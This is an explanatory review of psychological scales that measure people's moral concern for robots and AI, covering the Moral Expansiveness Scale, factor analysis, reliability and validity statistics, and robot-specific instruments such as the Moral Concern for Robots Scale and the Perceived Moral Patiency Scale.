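# Scales of Moral Concern for Robots and AI, and Whether They Are Valid

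## What the scales try to measure and how a scale is tested

Scales of moral concern are questionnaires that psychologists use to estimate how much the interests of a person, animal or thing matter to a respondent. The early scales asked about other people, animals and nature. Since the 2000s, researchers have also asked about robots, chatbots and other AI systems, existing or imagined, which the field calls artificial entities. People cite the answers in arguments about the welfare and legal standing of AI, usually as the percentage of the public that cares about these entities.

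The meaning of a survey percentage depends first on the question asked. The AI, Morality, and Sentience survey (AIMS) is a study of US public opinion that began in 2021. In 2023, its researchers asked two samples whether they agreed that certain machines deserve respect. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) reports that 55.7% agreed when the statement concerned "robots/AIs" and 71.1% when it concerned "sentient robots/AIs". Sentience here means the capacity for positive and negative experiences. Different people answered the two versions, so some of the gap may come from the samples, but the target (the entity that a question asks about) had also changed from machines in general to machines that can feel. Neither version asked about a chatbot that the respondents had used. Readers of such a survey therefore need to know what the researchers asked and what evidence they have that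 the answers measure concern.

### Patients, circles and concern

A moral patient is an entity that can be wronged, and a moral agent is one that can do wrong. An entity is often one but not the other. A hawk that kills a chipmunk does nothing wrong, to take an example from Philosophy Now's *Man in the Middle*, but a person who tortured the hawk might well wrong it. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) cites earlier findings of the opposite pattern for systems such as ChatGPT, to which people attribute more moral agency than moral patiency. It also notes that research on AI as an agent has outpaced research on AI as a patient. A survey on whether a chatbot is to blame for bad advice therefore doesn't measure whether people think the chatbot can be mistreated.

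Moral consideration, or moral concern, means regarding an entity's interests or treatment as mattering for its own sake. In a radio interview quoted in *The History of AI Rights Research* (Harris, 2022), Christoph Bartneck, who has run experiments on the abuse of robots, argued that it makes no sense to feel sorry for a robot, but that people should still be gentle with robots because cruelty to a representation of a human reflects badly on whoever commits it. He could therefore agree that mistreating a robot is wrong without giving the robot any moral consideration, and a questionnaire with only that statement on it would wrongly count him as having moral concern for robots.

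The moral circle is the boundary around the entities that a person thinks worthy of moral consideration, which is close to the definition Laham (2009) gives in *Expanding the moral circle*. The philosopher Peter Singer popularized the image in 1981 with his account of a circle that expands over time to include more kinds of being, an idea he took from the nineteenth-century historian W. E. H. Lecky. The image is a little crude, since a boundary has only an inside and an outside, but concern comes in degrees. That may be why *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* can note both that people routinely exclude AI from the circle and that they express some concern for its welfare and rights. The term moral expansiveness covers both how many kinds of entity a person is concerned about and how much concern each receives.

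### Four families of instrument, and which ones included machines

General scales list many kinds of entity and add up the answers into one score for how far a person's concern reaches. The Moral Expansiveness Scale, from *Moral expansiveness* (Crimston, Bain and colleagues, 2016), lists thirty entities, from family members to plants. Scales built for robots contain only statements about robots. *Measurement of Moral Concern for Robots* (Nomura, Kanda and Yamada, 2019) uses one of these, the Moral Concern for Robots Scale, to measure whether people believe that a robot has moral standing, deserves moral care and merits protection. Survey indices average the answers to several opinion questions from a large public survey. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) analyses the 2024 wave of AIMS, which has separate indices for moral concern for AI,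 the treatment of sentient AI and support for activism on its behalf, among others. Other measures have respondents rate one particular system, or each system on a list. AIMS includes some of these ratings too, as sliders for eleven types of AI.

Machines were a late addition to the general scales. Reed and Aquino's 2003 measure of "moral regard for outgroups" covered various groups of people. Susan Opotow's 1993 scope-of-justice scale had already reached beyond humans, and Crimston and colleagues place it among the earlier measures that covered animals or some other limited set of entities. Laham's 2009 list and the 2016 Moral Expansiveness Scale covered nonhumans too, but according to Harris neither included an artificial entity.

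Harris identifies two widely cited instruments of the same period that did include machines. Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner published the first in *Science* in 2007. They asked people about seven living human forms, three animals, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. The answers fell along two dimensions: agency, the capacity to think and act, and experience, the capacity to feel. They tied agency to responsibility and experience to rights. Waytz and colleagues published the second, the Individual Differences in Anthropomorphism Questionnaire, in 2010. It measures how readily a person sees human qualities in nonhuman things, from animals and clouds to robots and computers.

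Both of these measure mind perception, the thinking and feeling that a person attributes to an entity. The two research teams expected mind perception to be linked to moral concern, but their scales do not measure moral concern directly. For some years, then, psychologists had scales of moral concern that left out machines, and scales that included machines but did not measure concern for them. Robotics researchers had a similar gap. Nomura and colleagues published the Negative Attitude toward Robots Scale in 2006, and Harris found no item on it about moral attitudes.

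The early evidence on concern itself came from outside scale-building. In 2003 Batya Friedman and colleagues analysed what owners and fans of AIBO, Sony's robotic dog, had written in online forums. They found that 12% of members affirmed that AIBO had moral standing, and 3% wrote that it had or should have rights. Harris suspects that the researchers added moral standing to their coding scheme because forum members kept bringing it up. These figures are hard to compare with survey results because nobody asked the members about moral standing, and those who didn't mention it may still have had a view.

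Published lists of these measures can mislead readers about this history. *Psychological Perspectives Relevant to Artificial Sentience* (Pauketat, 2021) includes a table of the common measures of moral inclusion, and its example entities for Laham's measure include a robot and a whole brain emulation (a hypothetical computer copy of a brain). These examples most likely come from later studies. As Harris points out, anyone can add artificial entities to an existing scale, so two papers may both report using "Laham's measure" but have given respondents different lists.

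### From answers to a factor

Moral concern is a construct, a psychological quality that nobody can observe directly and that researchers infer from answers. The inference rests on a simple idea: if several answers all reflect the same underlying quality, they should rise and fall together across people. Factor analysis turns this into a model. For each item *i*,

x_i = λ_i F + e_i

where x_i is a person's answer, F is that person's position on the unobserved factor, λ_i (the loading) is how strongly the item reflects the factor, and e_i is whatever is peculiar to the item, including careless clicking. If all variables are on a standard scale and F is the only thing two items share, the correlation between them equals the product of their loadings. Items with loadings of 0.7 and 0.6 should correlate at 0.42.

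The analyst estimates the loadings from the observed correlations. Suppose answers to "robots deserve protection" and "robots should have rights" correlate strongly with each other, as do answers to "robots can feel pain" and "robots can feel fear", but the correlations between the two pairs are close to zero. A single factor cannot reproduce that pattern, so the model needs two.

In exploratory factor analysis, the analyst lets every item load on every factor, chooses how many factors to keep (often by comparing the data with random numbers), and then looks at which items group together. Pauketat and Anhis (2022), in *Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences*, did this with eight indices from earlier research and arrived at three dimensions, which they named mind perception, psychological expansion and practical consideration. The researchers chose these names by interpreting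 what the grouped indices have in common, since the analysis produces only loadings.

In confirmatory factor analysis, the analyst states in advance which items belong to which factor, usually sets all other loadings to zero, and checks how closely the correlations this model implies match those in the data. This is a harder test than exploratory analysis, particularly on a new sample, because exploratory analysis will find some grouping in almost any set of answers, and part of that grouping will be noise.

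### Reliability

A reliable scale ranks people consistently. The usual index is Cronbach's alpha, which in its standardised form is

α = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

where *k* is the number of items and *r* is their average correlation with one another. Alpha rises with both, and the effect of length is large:

| Average correlation *r* | 3 items | 10 items | 30 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
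| 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

Researchers commonly treat 0.7 as the lowest acceptable alpha. Because alpha rises with the number of items, thirty items that barely correlate can reach 0.7, while three items with a respectable average correlation of 0.3 fall short. Crimston and colleagues report an alpha of 0.92 for their thirty items, which by the formula corresponds to an average correlation of only about 0.28.

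A scale can have a high alpha and still measure more than one thing. Suppose a questionnaire has twenty items in two blocks of ten, with correlations of 0.5 between items in the same block and zero between items in different blocks. It measures two unrelated qualities, yet the average correlation over all 190 pairs of items is about 0.24 and alpha is 0.86, which many papers would describe as good. Finding out whether concern for machines is one quality or several requires factor analysis.

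Test-retest reliability is the correlation between the same people's scores on two occasions, typically some weeks apart. It can be low even when alpha is high. Respondents who have never thought about the moral standing of robots may form an opinion on the spot, answer every item consistently with it, and form a different opinion by the second test.

### Validity

A scale can be consistent and still measure the wrong thing. If respondents picture a film android whenever they read "robot", their answers may be consistent across items and similar on a retest, but have little bearing on their moral concern for a warehouse robot.

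Evidence of validity comes mostly from correlations with other measures. Convergent validity means that scores go along with measures they should resemble; a scale of concern for robots ought to correlate with, say, support for rules against abusing them. Discriminant validity means that scores do not go along with things they should be independent of, such as a habit of agreeing with whatever statement comes next. Unreliability complicates both, because it weakens every correlation:

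observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

Two scales that measure exactly the same quality, each with a reliability of 0.7, will correlate at only 0.7 because of random measurement error. A researcher could wrongly conclude from this correlation that the scales measure partly different things.

Predictive validity is evidence that a scale's scores predict some other judgment or behaviour. Nomura and colleagues claim it for their robot scale because, in an online survey of 200 respondents, scores predicted people's intentions to behave prosocially. Predicting intentions reported in a questionnaire is much weaker evidence than predicting acts that take time or money.

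Comparing groups also requires measurement invariance, which means that the scale works the same way in each group. If people in one country take "robot" to mean a companion and people in another take it to mean a factory arm, people with the same degree of concern will give different answers, and a gap in average scores may reflect only the different meanings. Researchers test for invariance by checking whether the groups share the same factors, the same loadings and the same baseline answer to each item at a given level of the factor.

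Published scales for robots meet these standards unevenly. Reviewers for the HRI Scale Database, in *Measurement of Moral Concern for Robots (MCRS)* (2024), applied a checklist of thirteen yes-or-no points to the scale of Nomura and colleagues and credited it with five (38%). It passed for explaining how the items were developed, for an exploratory analysis and the choice of the number of factors, and for reporting some test of reliability and of validity. Its failures included not defining the construct, not listing the final items and not testing the factor structure a second time. Much of this concerns reporting, and the paper presenting the scale is two pages long, so the low mark may reflect limited space more than the quality of the research. The missing definition is more serious, because without it nobody can judge whether the items cover the construct.

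The Perceived Moral Patiency Scale, another instrument for robots, did better on the points about structure. In *Perceived Moral Patiency Scale (PMP)* (2024), the database's reviewers credited it with a factor-structure test and a list of final items, but not with reporting the loadings of all items. Even a full score would leave a scale's validity and reliability uncertain, because the validity point requires only that the researchers reported a test, however weak, and the examples given for reliability are all indices of the same general kind as alpha and don't include retesting.

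### Three views of what a score means

Researchers who use these scales disagree about what the answers reflect. One view is that moral concern is a general trait, so someone who cares about chimpanzees and coral reefs will also tend to care more about robots than someone who cares only about family. Another is that concern for machines has its own structure, with components that a list of people, animals and landscapes cannot reveal, so it needs its own scales. The third is that concern depends on the particular system, so a score for "robots" or "AI" averages over reactions to very different things. The Sentience Institute, the research organisation that runs AIMS, criticises most social science models for treating AI as "a single monolith".

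## The view that moral concern is one general trait

If moral concern is one general trait, people fall along a single continuum, and a person's place on it should help predict how they will regard an entity they have never thought about, such as a household robot. Crimston and colleagues made the most developed case for such a continuum in 2016. They wrote about people, animals and nature, so applying their argument to machines extends it.

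### The case for a single score

Crimston and colleagues first argue that a measure should capture the depth of concern as well as its breadth. Earlier researchers had asked people to circle the entities inside their moral circle or cross out those outside it. These answers show where the boundary lies but not how strongly people feel about the entities inside it. A person who pays more for milk from well-kept cows and a person who thinks cows deserve only a passing thought might both circle "cow".

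Second, they argue that no existing measure captured how far a person's concern extends. Moral foundations questionnaires measure which considerations (harm, fairness, loyalty, authority, purity) people use to judge right and wrong. Moral identity scales measure how much people value being caring or honest as part of who they are, but someone can value those traits and still apply them to very few others. Universalism values, such as equality or a world at peace, are broad ideals with no particular recipient.

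Their third argument is that including an entity in moral concern gives it a claim on time, money and other limited resources, so a measure of moral inclusion should reflect a willingness to give some of these up.

A single score for moral concern makes little sense unless people who care more about some kinds of entities also tend to care more about others. The 2016 paper mentions several things that might widen a person's concern, including perspective-taking, reasoning that one's own interests matter no more than anybody else's, and having one's basic needs met. If such influences act on a person's outlook as a whole, concern for foreigners, dolphins and forests should rise together, and concern for robots might rise with them. *Moral expansiveness around the world* later treated breadth of concern as a characteristic of whole populations, comparing it across 36 countries and linking it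 to social conditions such as trust.

### How the full scale works

The thirty entities of the Moral Expansiveness Scale fall into ten categories of three. Respondents first read about the idea of moral circles and then place each entity in one of four:

- The inner circle (3 points) is for entities that deserve the "highest level of moral concern and standing". Respondents have an obligation to ensure the welfare of these entities and feel personally responsible for their treatment.
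- The outer circle (2 points) is for entities that deserve "moderate moral concern and consideration". Respondents still care about their treatment, but their sense of obligation and responsibility is "greatly reduced".
- The fringes of moral concern (1 point) are for entities that deserve "minimal moral concern and standing", and towards which respondents have no obligation or personal responsibility.
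- Outside the moral boundary (0 points) are entities that deserve no concern or standing. Concern for their treatment would be "extreme or nonsensical".

The thirty scores add up to a total between 0 and 90, and each category's score can range from 0 to 9. The table shows each category's final wording for Americans and its average score in the first study.

| Category | Entities | Mean |
|---|---|---|
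| Family and friends | family member, close friend, partner or spouse | 8.90 |
| Ingroup | American citizen, somebody from your neighborhood, co-worker | 6.40 |
| Revered | charity worker, US soldier, US President | 5.39 |
| Stigmatized | refugee, homosexual, mentally challenged individual | 5.35 |
| Outgroup | somebody with different religious beliefs, foreign citizen, member of opposing political party | 4.52 |
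| High-sentience animals | chimpanzee, dolphin, cow | 3.85 |
| Environment | coral reef, old-growth forest, Grand Canyon National Park | 3.53 |
| Low-sentience animals | chicken, fish, bee | 2.64 |
| Plants | redwood tree, apple tree, rose bush | 2.52 |
| Villains | murderer, terrorist, child molester | 1.10 |

Adding up the points combines breadth and depth of concern into one score. A respondent who places all thirty entities on the fringes scores 30, as does one who places ten in the inner circle and twenty outside. This also happens with real respondents. Using a version for children, *The developmental origins of moral concern* found that total concern stayed flat with age while its spread across entities changed.

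### What the first samples showed

The first study recruited 126 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The researchers excluded nine who failed attention checks or appeared not to have engaged with the task, including anyone who scored villains higher than family or ingroup members. That last rule catches random clicking, but it would also remove someone who sincerely held such unusual moral views.

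The remaining 117 people had a mean total of 44.21 (SD = 12.30), and their scores spanned 67 points. The mean is about 1.5 points per entity, halfway between the fringes and the outer circle. Cronbach's alpha was .92. Scores were not significantly related to age, gender, religiosity or political conservatism, although the correlation with economic conservatism (−.18) narrowly missed significance in this small sample.

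Ratings of family and friends were so close to the maximum that they hardly distinguish one respondent from another, and they correlate at only .15 with the total score. Villains were rated lowest, below rose bushes and apple trees.

The correlations between categories are better evidence on the general trait than alpha is, since a long scale can reach a high alpha with weakly related items. They ranged from −.25, between family and villains, to .81, between the two groups of animals. Ingroup, outgroup, revered and stigmatized people form one cluster, and animals, plants and environments form another. The average correlation is about .64 within each cluster and about .30 between them. The correlation between clusters is still positive, as the general-trait view requires, and Americans who cared more about foreigners and refugees tended to care more about cows and forests. But concern for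 strangers and concern for nature are much less closely related than a single total suggests, and concern for villains had almost nothing to do with concern for anything nonhuman. Crimston and colleagues concede part of this when they write that "an expansive moral world could take multiple forms" and give the example of someone who has more concern for the environment than for outgroup members.

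A simple model helps to show how much of this the general-trait view can absorb. Write person *p*'s concern for entity *j* as

y_pj = m + a_p + b_j + c_pj

where m is the overall average, a_p is how generous the person is across all entities, b_j is how much concern the entity attracts from people in general, and c_pj is whatever is peculiar to this person's attitude to this entity. The general trait is a_p. A total score estimates it well because the peculiar parts mostly cancel out over thirty entities, but they don't cancel when the question is about one entity. *A variance component analysis of the moral circle* reports two studies that separate these sources, with 836 participants from the Netherlands, the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. The person, the entity and the combination of the two each explained a substantial share of the variation in moral concern. So there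 is a general trait, and predicting someone's concern for a given entity takes more than knowing it.

Later researchers have reproduced the scale's internal consistency. McGrath and Haslam (2020), in *Development and validation of the Harm Concept Breadth Scale*, gave it to 339 Australian psychology students and again found an alpha of .92. The mean was 44.67, almost the same as the first American result. But the mean is less stable than this suggests, because it was 54.13 in the second 2016 study, which recruited from the same online marketplace and used the same instructions as the first. A ten-point gap between the two 2016 samples, each of about 120 people, is far too large to be chance.

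A Chinese adaptation shows that a scale can have high internal consistency and still contain several components. *People Who Identify with All of Humanity Make Less of a Moral Distinction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used eighteen human entities and no animals, plants or landscapes. Alpha was .89 among 301 respondents, but in an exploratory analysis with four factors, correlations between the factors ranged from −.09 to .68. The researchers chose four factors because they expected four layers of concern. The same model fitted a second sample of 303 acceptably and a third, of 151, only in part. The researchers then scored people on the gap between their concern for the inner circle and for the fringes, which a total score would not have shown.

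### What the total goes along with

If the scale measures how far concern reaches, its scores should correlate with related qualities, but not so strongly that the scale is redundant. The tests of this used two samples, again recruited online.

| Measure | 119 people | 289 people |
|---|---|---|
| Care/harm foundation | .26 | .28 |
| Fairness foundation | .09 | .19 |
| Ingroup loyalty foundation | −.31 | −.10 |
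| Authority foundation | −.27 | −.22 |
| Purity foundation | −.24 | −.13 |
| Moral identity, as private self-image | .12 | .26 |
| Moral identity, as public expression | .08 | .06 |
| Universalism values | .36 | .38 |
| Empathic concern | | .24 |
| Perspective-taking | | .22 |
| Identification with all humanity | | .39 |
| Connectedness to nature | | .39 |

The correlations mostly run in the directions the theory predicts. People with higher total scores care more about harm, endorse universalist values more and rely less on loyalty, authority and purity. Results for moral identity differed between the two samples. The conclusion that it was unrelated to moral expansiveness came from the smaller sample, but in the larger one its private side correlated with moral expansiveness at .26, about as strongly as empathy did.

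Even at the highest correlation, .39, the two measures share only about 15% of their variance. Measurement error can't account for the gap. The universalism items had an alpha of .83, and if the moral scale's reliability is .92, correcting for error in both raises the observed correlation only from .36 to about .41. The scale therefore measures something that the older questionnaires don't.

Mind perception was a harder test because earlier research had already tied it to moral rights. In a further study, 91 people rated how capable each of the thirty entities was of feeling fear and pain. Their average rating correlated with the moral total at .30, the weak end of the predicted "moderate to strong relationship". A tendency to see feelings in many kinds of entity therefore accounts for about 9% of the differences in moral expansiveness. Ratings of how warm society considers each entity had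 a similar correlation with the moral total, at .33 among 87 people.

Results like these are a lenient test, because the researchers read every correlation from about .2 to .4 as overlap without redundancy and would probably have read .5 the same way. A stronger test is whether a scale is unrelated to something that might have explained its scores away, such as a habit of drawing every category broadly. McGrath and Haslam asked their students seventeen questions about borderline cases, such as whether yeast is an animal and whether chess is a sport, and counted the yeses. Moral expansiveness correlated with this count at .09, which was not significant, and at only .10 with their own scale, which measures how broadly people apply words such as "bullying" and "trauma". So a high moral expansiveness score doesn't simply reflect a tendency to say yes to marginal cases. Their correlations with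 empathy were weaker than the original ones, at .17 for empathic concern and .08 for perspective-taking.

### The ten-item short form

The full scale's thirty judgments take time, and some of its entities are politically divisive. *Moral expansiveness short form* (Crimston, Hornsey and colleagues, 2018) cuts the list to ten, one from each category. The researchers gave the full scale to 143 people who had responded to an invitation after reading a popular article on moral decisions, ran a separate factor analysis on each category, and kept the entity with the highest loading in each. The ten are a family member, a citizen of your country, somebody with different religious beliefs, a charity or aid worker, a mentally challenged individual, a murderer, a dolphin, a fish, an old-growth forest and an apple tree.

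Ten separate analyses can identify the most typical member of each category, but they cannot test whether the categories belong together. Their more modest purpose was to keep the original range of entities.

In this pilot sample, alpha fell from .94 for the thirty items to .84 for the chosen ten. Under the standard formula for alpha, losing twenty items would produce almost exactly this drop, so the ten correlated with one another about as strongly, on average, as the full thirty did. The two versions correlated at .984, but the authors call this figure inflated because the ten items count in both scores. If all thirty items were equally correlated, at the level an alpha of .94 implies, any ten would correlate at about .94 with the total, which includes them, and at about .87 with the other twenty. The authors also used the same answers to choose the ten items, which would tend to raise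 the figure further.

In a fairer comparison, the researchers randomly assigned 518 new participants to one version or the other. The full scale correlated at .45 with identification with all humanity, .47 with connectedness to nature and .46 with universalism, while the short form correlated at .38, .38 and .36. None of the differences was significant, though all three favoured the full scale and the last came close (p = .054).

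The short form was tested for discriminant validity, which nobody had done for the original. Among 584 people, its scores were unrelated to extraversion, emotional stability and self-esteem (correlations of .02 to .04). Their correlation with a tendency to give socially desirable answers was .09, too small to explain much.

The scale did less well when 307 of these people answered it again five weeks later. Their two sets of scores correlated at .61. If the scale's internal consistency was .84, as in the pilot, random error in the items would explain only part of the change, since correcting for it would raise the correlation to only about .73. Crimston and colleagues suggest that judgments about who deserves concern may depend partly on context. That is plausible, but it weakens the idea of a stable trait. People whose concern for a dolphin or a murderer shifts within weeks are unlikely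 to have firmer opinions about robots.

Two later samples also raise doubts about consistency. Song, Klebl and Bastian (2023), in *Awe promotes moral expansiveness via the small-self*, used the short form to test whether people who often feel awe have wider moral concern. Alpha was .76 among 288 Australian students and .58 among 197 American adults. By the formula, these imply average correlations between items of about .24 and .12, compared with .34 in the pilot. Each item on the short form comes from a different category, so any correlation between items must reflect something that runs across categories, and in the American sample that correlation was weak.

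The link with politics illustrates how much the total score depends on which entities are listed. Among the 518 participants, the full scale correlated with economic conservatism at −.25 and with social conservatism at −.18. On the short form, the correlations were −.08 and −.11, and neither was significant. The authors attribute this to the removal of refugees, terrorists and national leaders, and consider the short form a cleaner measure. However, Song and colleagues found significant correlations of −.15 and −.16 between the short form and economic conservatism. Their correlations with social conservatism were −.12 and −.14, of which only the Australian one was significant. Together, these samples fit a weak negative link better than no link.

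### Adding a machine to the list

Neither the full scale nor the short form lists an artificial entity. The closest category, objects such as rocks, was tried and then dropped. Most participants had trouble thinking about the moral standing of objects, and alpha for the three object items was .54, compared with .61 to .92 for the other categories. Respondents who think of a robot as an appliance may have the same trouble with a question about robots, while those who think of it as a kind of pet will not.

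The makers of a later 12-item version added robots to the list, but a total that includes a robot may reveal little about how people regard it. Suppose that two people complete the short form with one extra entity:

| Entity | Person A | Person B |
|---|---|---|
| Family member | 3 | 3 |
| Citizen of your country | 2 | 3 |
| Charity or aid worker | 2 | 3 |
| Mentally challenged individual | 2 | 2 |
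| Somebody with different religious beliefs | 2 | 2 |
| Dolphin | 1 | 2 |
| Fish | 1 | 1 |
| Old-growth forest | 0 | 0 |
| Apple tree | 0 | 0 |
| Murderer | 0 | 0 |
| Robot | 3 | 0 |
| **Total** | **16** | **16** |

A feels obliged to ensure the robot's welfare, while B thinks concern for it is extreme or nonsensical. A researcher who had only their total scores would report that the two are equally expansive, which is true in a sense but would not help predict how either would treat a robot.

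A defender of the general trait could answer that such pairs prove little. Any summary score hides differences of this kind, and people as devoted to robots as A may be rare. What matters is how well the total predicts concern for robots across many people. The scale's own statistics give an idea of the best that a typical new item could do. With thirty items and their average correlation of about .28, a new item that correlated with the others at the same average level would correlate with the total at

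(30 × .28) / √(30 + 30 × 29 × .28) ≈ .51

A total with that correlation would explain about a quarter of the variation in answers to a single question about robots. The rest would be random error and whatever people think about robots in particular. This estimate assumes that answers about robots correlate with the total as strongly as answers to an average item do. They might instead resemble answers about villains, another item on the list, which are nearly unrelated to answers about every nonhuman category. Answers about people, animals and trees can't show which is true.

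A score of zero is also ambiguous, because respondents can give it for different reasons. Crimston and colleagues ask whether villains fall outside the boundary because respondents deny that they can suffer or because respondents want them punished. The desire to punish seems more likely when the target is a terrorist. Respondents would usually give a robot a zero because they think it can't be harmed and so see no reason for concern.

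### Concern and responsibility in one answer

The four circles also combine the judgment that an entity deserves concern with the judgment that the respondent has an obligation towards it and feels responsible for its treatment. When a respondent moves an entity inward, both go up. The scale's developers did this deliberately, because they hold that recognising an entity's moral standing means more when it comes with a commitment to act on it. Some researchers go further and define the moral circle by responsibility. *How Does Type of Moral Responsibility Affect the Extent of the Moral Circle?* (2025) describes it as the entities towards which a person feels morally responsible.

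The total may partly measure how dutiful people are in general. Crimston and colleagues tested this in their fifth study, in which 87 people completed the scale and seven items on social responsibility, such as agreement that there is no excuse for taking advantage of others. The two correlated at .16, which was not significant, and the moral total still predicted willingness to sacrifice oneself after controlling for social responsibility.

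The reply is only partly convincing. With 87 people, a correlation of .16 is compatible with a true value from about −.05 to .36, so the study can't exclude a link as strong as the one with universalism. The seven items had an alpha of only .67, which would also have lowered the observed correlation. More importantly, the study measured a general sense of duty, but the problem with the circles arises each time a person places an entity. Even someone who isn't especially dutiful has to decide whether to place it by what it deserves or by what they owe it.

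In one experiment, Song and colleagues kept the thirty entities but asked respondents how much moral concern they felt for each, from 1 to 7, instead of asking about obligations and responsibilities. Alpha was .95 among 167 students, so the ratings were at least as internally consistent as with the original wording.

For machines, the difference between concern and personal obligation could be large, because people may think that the duties belong to somebody else. A respondent might believe that a robot capable of suffering would deserve strong protection, and that its manufacturer and the courts should provide it. The inner circle matches her level of concern but includes a personal obligation that she doesn't accept, while the fringes match her level of obligation but imply that the robot deserves only minimal concern. If she chooses the fringes, she adds one point to her total, the same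 as a respondent who thinks that robots hardly matter.

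## The view that concern for machines has its own structure

Two respondents who both place a robot on the fringes of moral concern may disagree about how to treat it. One may think that nobody should smash the robot, that its owner may sell it, and that it ought to obey. The other may think that people should be polite to robots but see nothing wrong with scrapping one. Researchers who build scales for robots hold that a single rating doesn't capture these differences, and that only items written about machines can.

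One argument for this view is that people do things to machines that they don't do to dolphins or neighbours, such as switching them off, reprogramming them and wiping their memory. There is no reason to include these actions in a questionnaire about people, animals and trees. Another argument is that several items could distinguish between the reasons respondents may have for giving a robot zero.

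The view is right only if answers about machines separate into components, the same components appear in new samples, and those components are specific to machines. A pattern that appears whatever people are asked about would not be a structure of concern for machines. The existing scales offer good evidence that components exist and recur, but much less evidence that they are specific to machines.

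### The Moral Concern for Robots Scale

The work that led to the first of these scales began with the general idea of moral expansiveness. In *Preliminary Investigation of Moral Expansiveness for Robots* (2019), Nomura, Otsubo and Kanda had twenty-five students in Japan interact with a robot that behaved in either a "relational" or a "non-relational" way, and then told them that it had been disposed of. Students who expected more rapport with the robot showed more moral expansiveness towards it. With twenty-five people, a correlation must reach about .40 to be statistically significant, so the experiment could detect only strong effects. However, it covered disposal, a kind of treatment that the Moral Expansiveness Scale does not include.

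Nomura, Kanda and Yamada then wrote the first version of the Moral Concern for Robots Scale. In *Measurement of Moral Concern for Robots*, they claimed that it has concurrent validity, meaning that its scores agree with another measure taken at the same time, besides the predictive validity already described.

Reviewers for the HRI Scale Database found no full list of the scale's initial items and no account of how the researchers removed any, so readers cannot tell which ideas about robots were tried and dropped. The reviewers also gave no credit for meeting a rule of thumb that calls for ten respondents per initial item. With 200 respondents, the study could have met it only by starting with twenty items or fewer.

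A laboratory at Kyoto University developed the full scale. In *Development and Validation of Moral Concern for Robot Scale* (2025), Yamada, Kanda and Arimitsu had experts review the content of the items. They then ran an exploratory factor analysis on the answers of 500 people and a confirmatory analysis on those of another 500, and settled on three factors. They also tested whether the scale predicts people's reactions to short scenarios.

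This procedure fixes the main weaknesses of the 2019 version. Expert review can identify missing topics, which statistical analysis cannot do, because factor analysis only finds components for which somebody has written items. If no item mentions disposal, no disposal factor will appear, however strongly people feel about it. However, experts who all study social robots may overlook the same topics.

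The second sample guards against the chance groupings that exploratory analysis tends to pick up. Two unrelated items will still typically show a correlation of about .045, positive or negative, in a sample of 500, and about .07 in a sample of 200. The best items chosen from a long list will include some that look good partly because of these chance correlations, which a new sample won't repeat. A structure that also fits 500 new people is therefore unlikely to be an accident of the first sample.

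A second sample can't correct errors that both samples share, such as a tendency to picture a film android on reading "robot".

A robot questionnaire can have several factors without measuring several kinds of concern. The Robot Rights and Responsibilities Scale, by Mays, Cummings and Katz (2024), also has three factors: robots' rights, their responsibilities and their capabilities. Only the first is about what people owe to robots. The second is about robots' responsibilities as moral agents, and the third is about what people think robots can do. Reviewers for the HRI Scale Database credited the researchers with listing the final items, reporting every loading and testing the structure again (*Robot's Rights and Responsibilities Scale*, 2025). The factors look sound, and they support separating beliefs about what robots can do from beliefs about what they are owed, but they don't show that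 concern itself has parts.

### The Perceived Moral Patiency Scale

The scale in *Perceived Moral Patiency of Social Robots* (Banks and Bowman, 2023) is the best-documented attempt to divide concern for robots into parts. It measures "the extent to which robots warrant moral consideration", and its parts come from moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and others developed. The theory's foundations are care, fairness, loyalty, authority, purity and, in later versions, liberty. The moral foundations questionnaires based on this theory ask which considerations a person relies on, whereas Banks and Bowman asked which kinds of moral treatment a person thinks a robot deserves.

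Jaime Banks laid the groundwork in an exploratory study published in 2021. Estrella (2024), in a poster also titled *Perceived Moral Patiency of Social Robots*, describes its method. Participants watched an introductory video of one of three robots (a mechanical one, a humanoid or a spider), each named Ray. Guided by twelve moral dimensions from moral foundations theory, 465 people then wrote 1,395 stories about how people might treat Ray. In these stories, a robot's standing depended largely on whether the humans recognised it as a person or insisted on the boundary between human and machine.

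The stories are good evidence that people can imagine wronging or benefiting a robot in many ways, including ways that have nothing to do with physical damage. They are weaker evidence that people categorize these wrongs and benefits as the theory does, because Banks gave participants the moral dimensions to write about. If she had only asked what would be wrong to do to Ray, some of the dimensions might hardly have appeared.

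The final scale has three items for each foundation. The table gives them in shortened form.

| Foundation | People should … |
|---|---|
| Care | consider the robot's opinions; talk with it; help it achieve its goals |
| Fairness | treat it as an equal; advocate equal rights for it; treat it as they treat humans |
| Authority | respect it; admire its skills; obey it |
| Loyalty | give it someone who always has its back; give it a devoted protector; support its purpose |
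| Purity | shield it from violent or lewd media; shield it from humanity's harsh realities; let it take in only wholesome information |
| Liberty | program it to be free; free it from others' control; give it free rein |

Banks and Bowman developed the scale over three studies. They report that the six factors hold both when people judge robots in principle (global judgments) and when they judge a robot in a particular context (local judgments), but that the two kinds of judgment are distinct. So a person can use the same six categories for both and still think that a particular robot deserves more or less concern than robots in general.

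In their notes on model fit, they mention the chi-square statistic (χ²), which readers of such papers often misread. It tests whether a model fits perfectly. With eighteen items, a confirmatory model has 18 × 19 / 2 = 171 variances and covariances to reproduce. A six-factor model estimates 51 quantities (18 loadings, 18 error variances and 15 correlations between factors), which leaves 120 degrees of freedom. If the model were perfect, χ² would exceed about 147 only one time in twenty.

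No simple model of human attitudes fits perfectly, and a larger sample makes any imperfection easier to detect. For this reason researchers also report measures of approximate fit, such as the root mean square error of approximation:

RMSEA = √((χ² − df) / (df × (N − 1)))

Here df is the degrees of freedom and N is the number of respondents. Many researchers accept RMSEA values up to about .06 or .08. A six-factor model with an RMSEA of .06 would have a chi-square of about 249 with 300 respondents and about 552 with 1,000. Both values are high enough to reject perfect fit, although the model is equally close to the truth in both cases. Banks and Bowman therefore report chi-square "for completeness" and rightly add that studies rarely support the hypothesis of perfect fit. However, approximate fit is a lenient standard, and several different models of the same answers can meet it.

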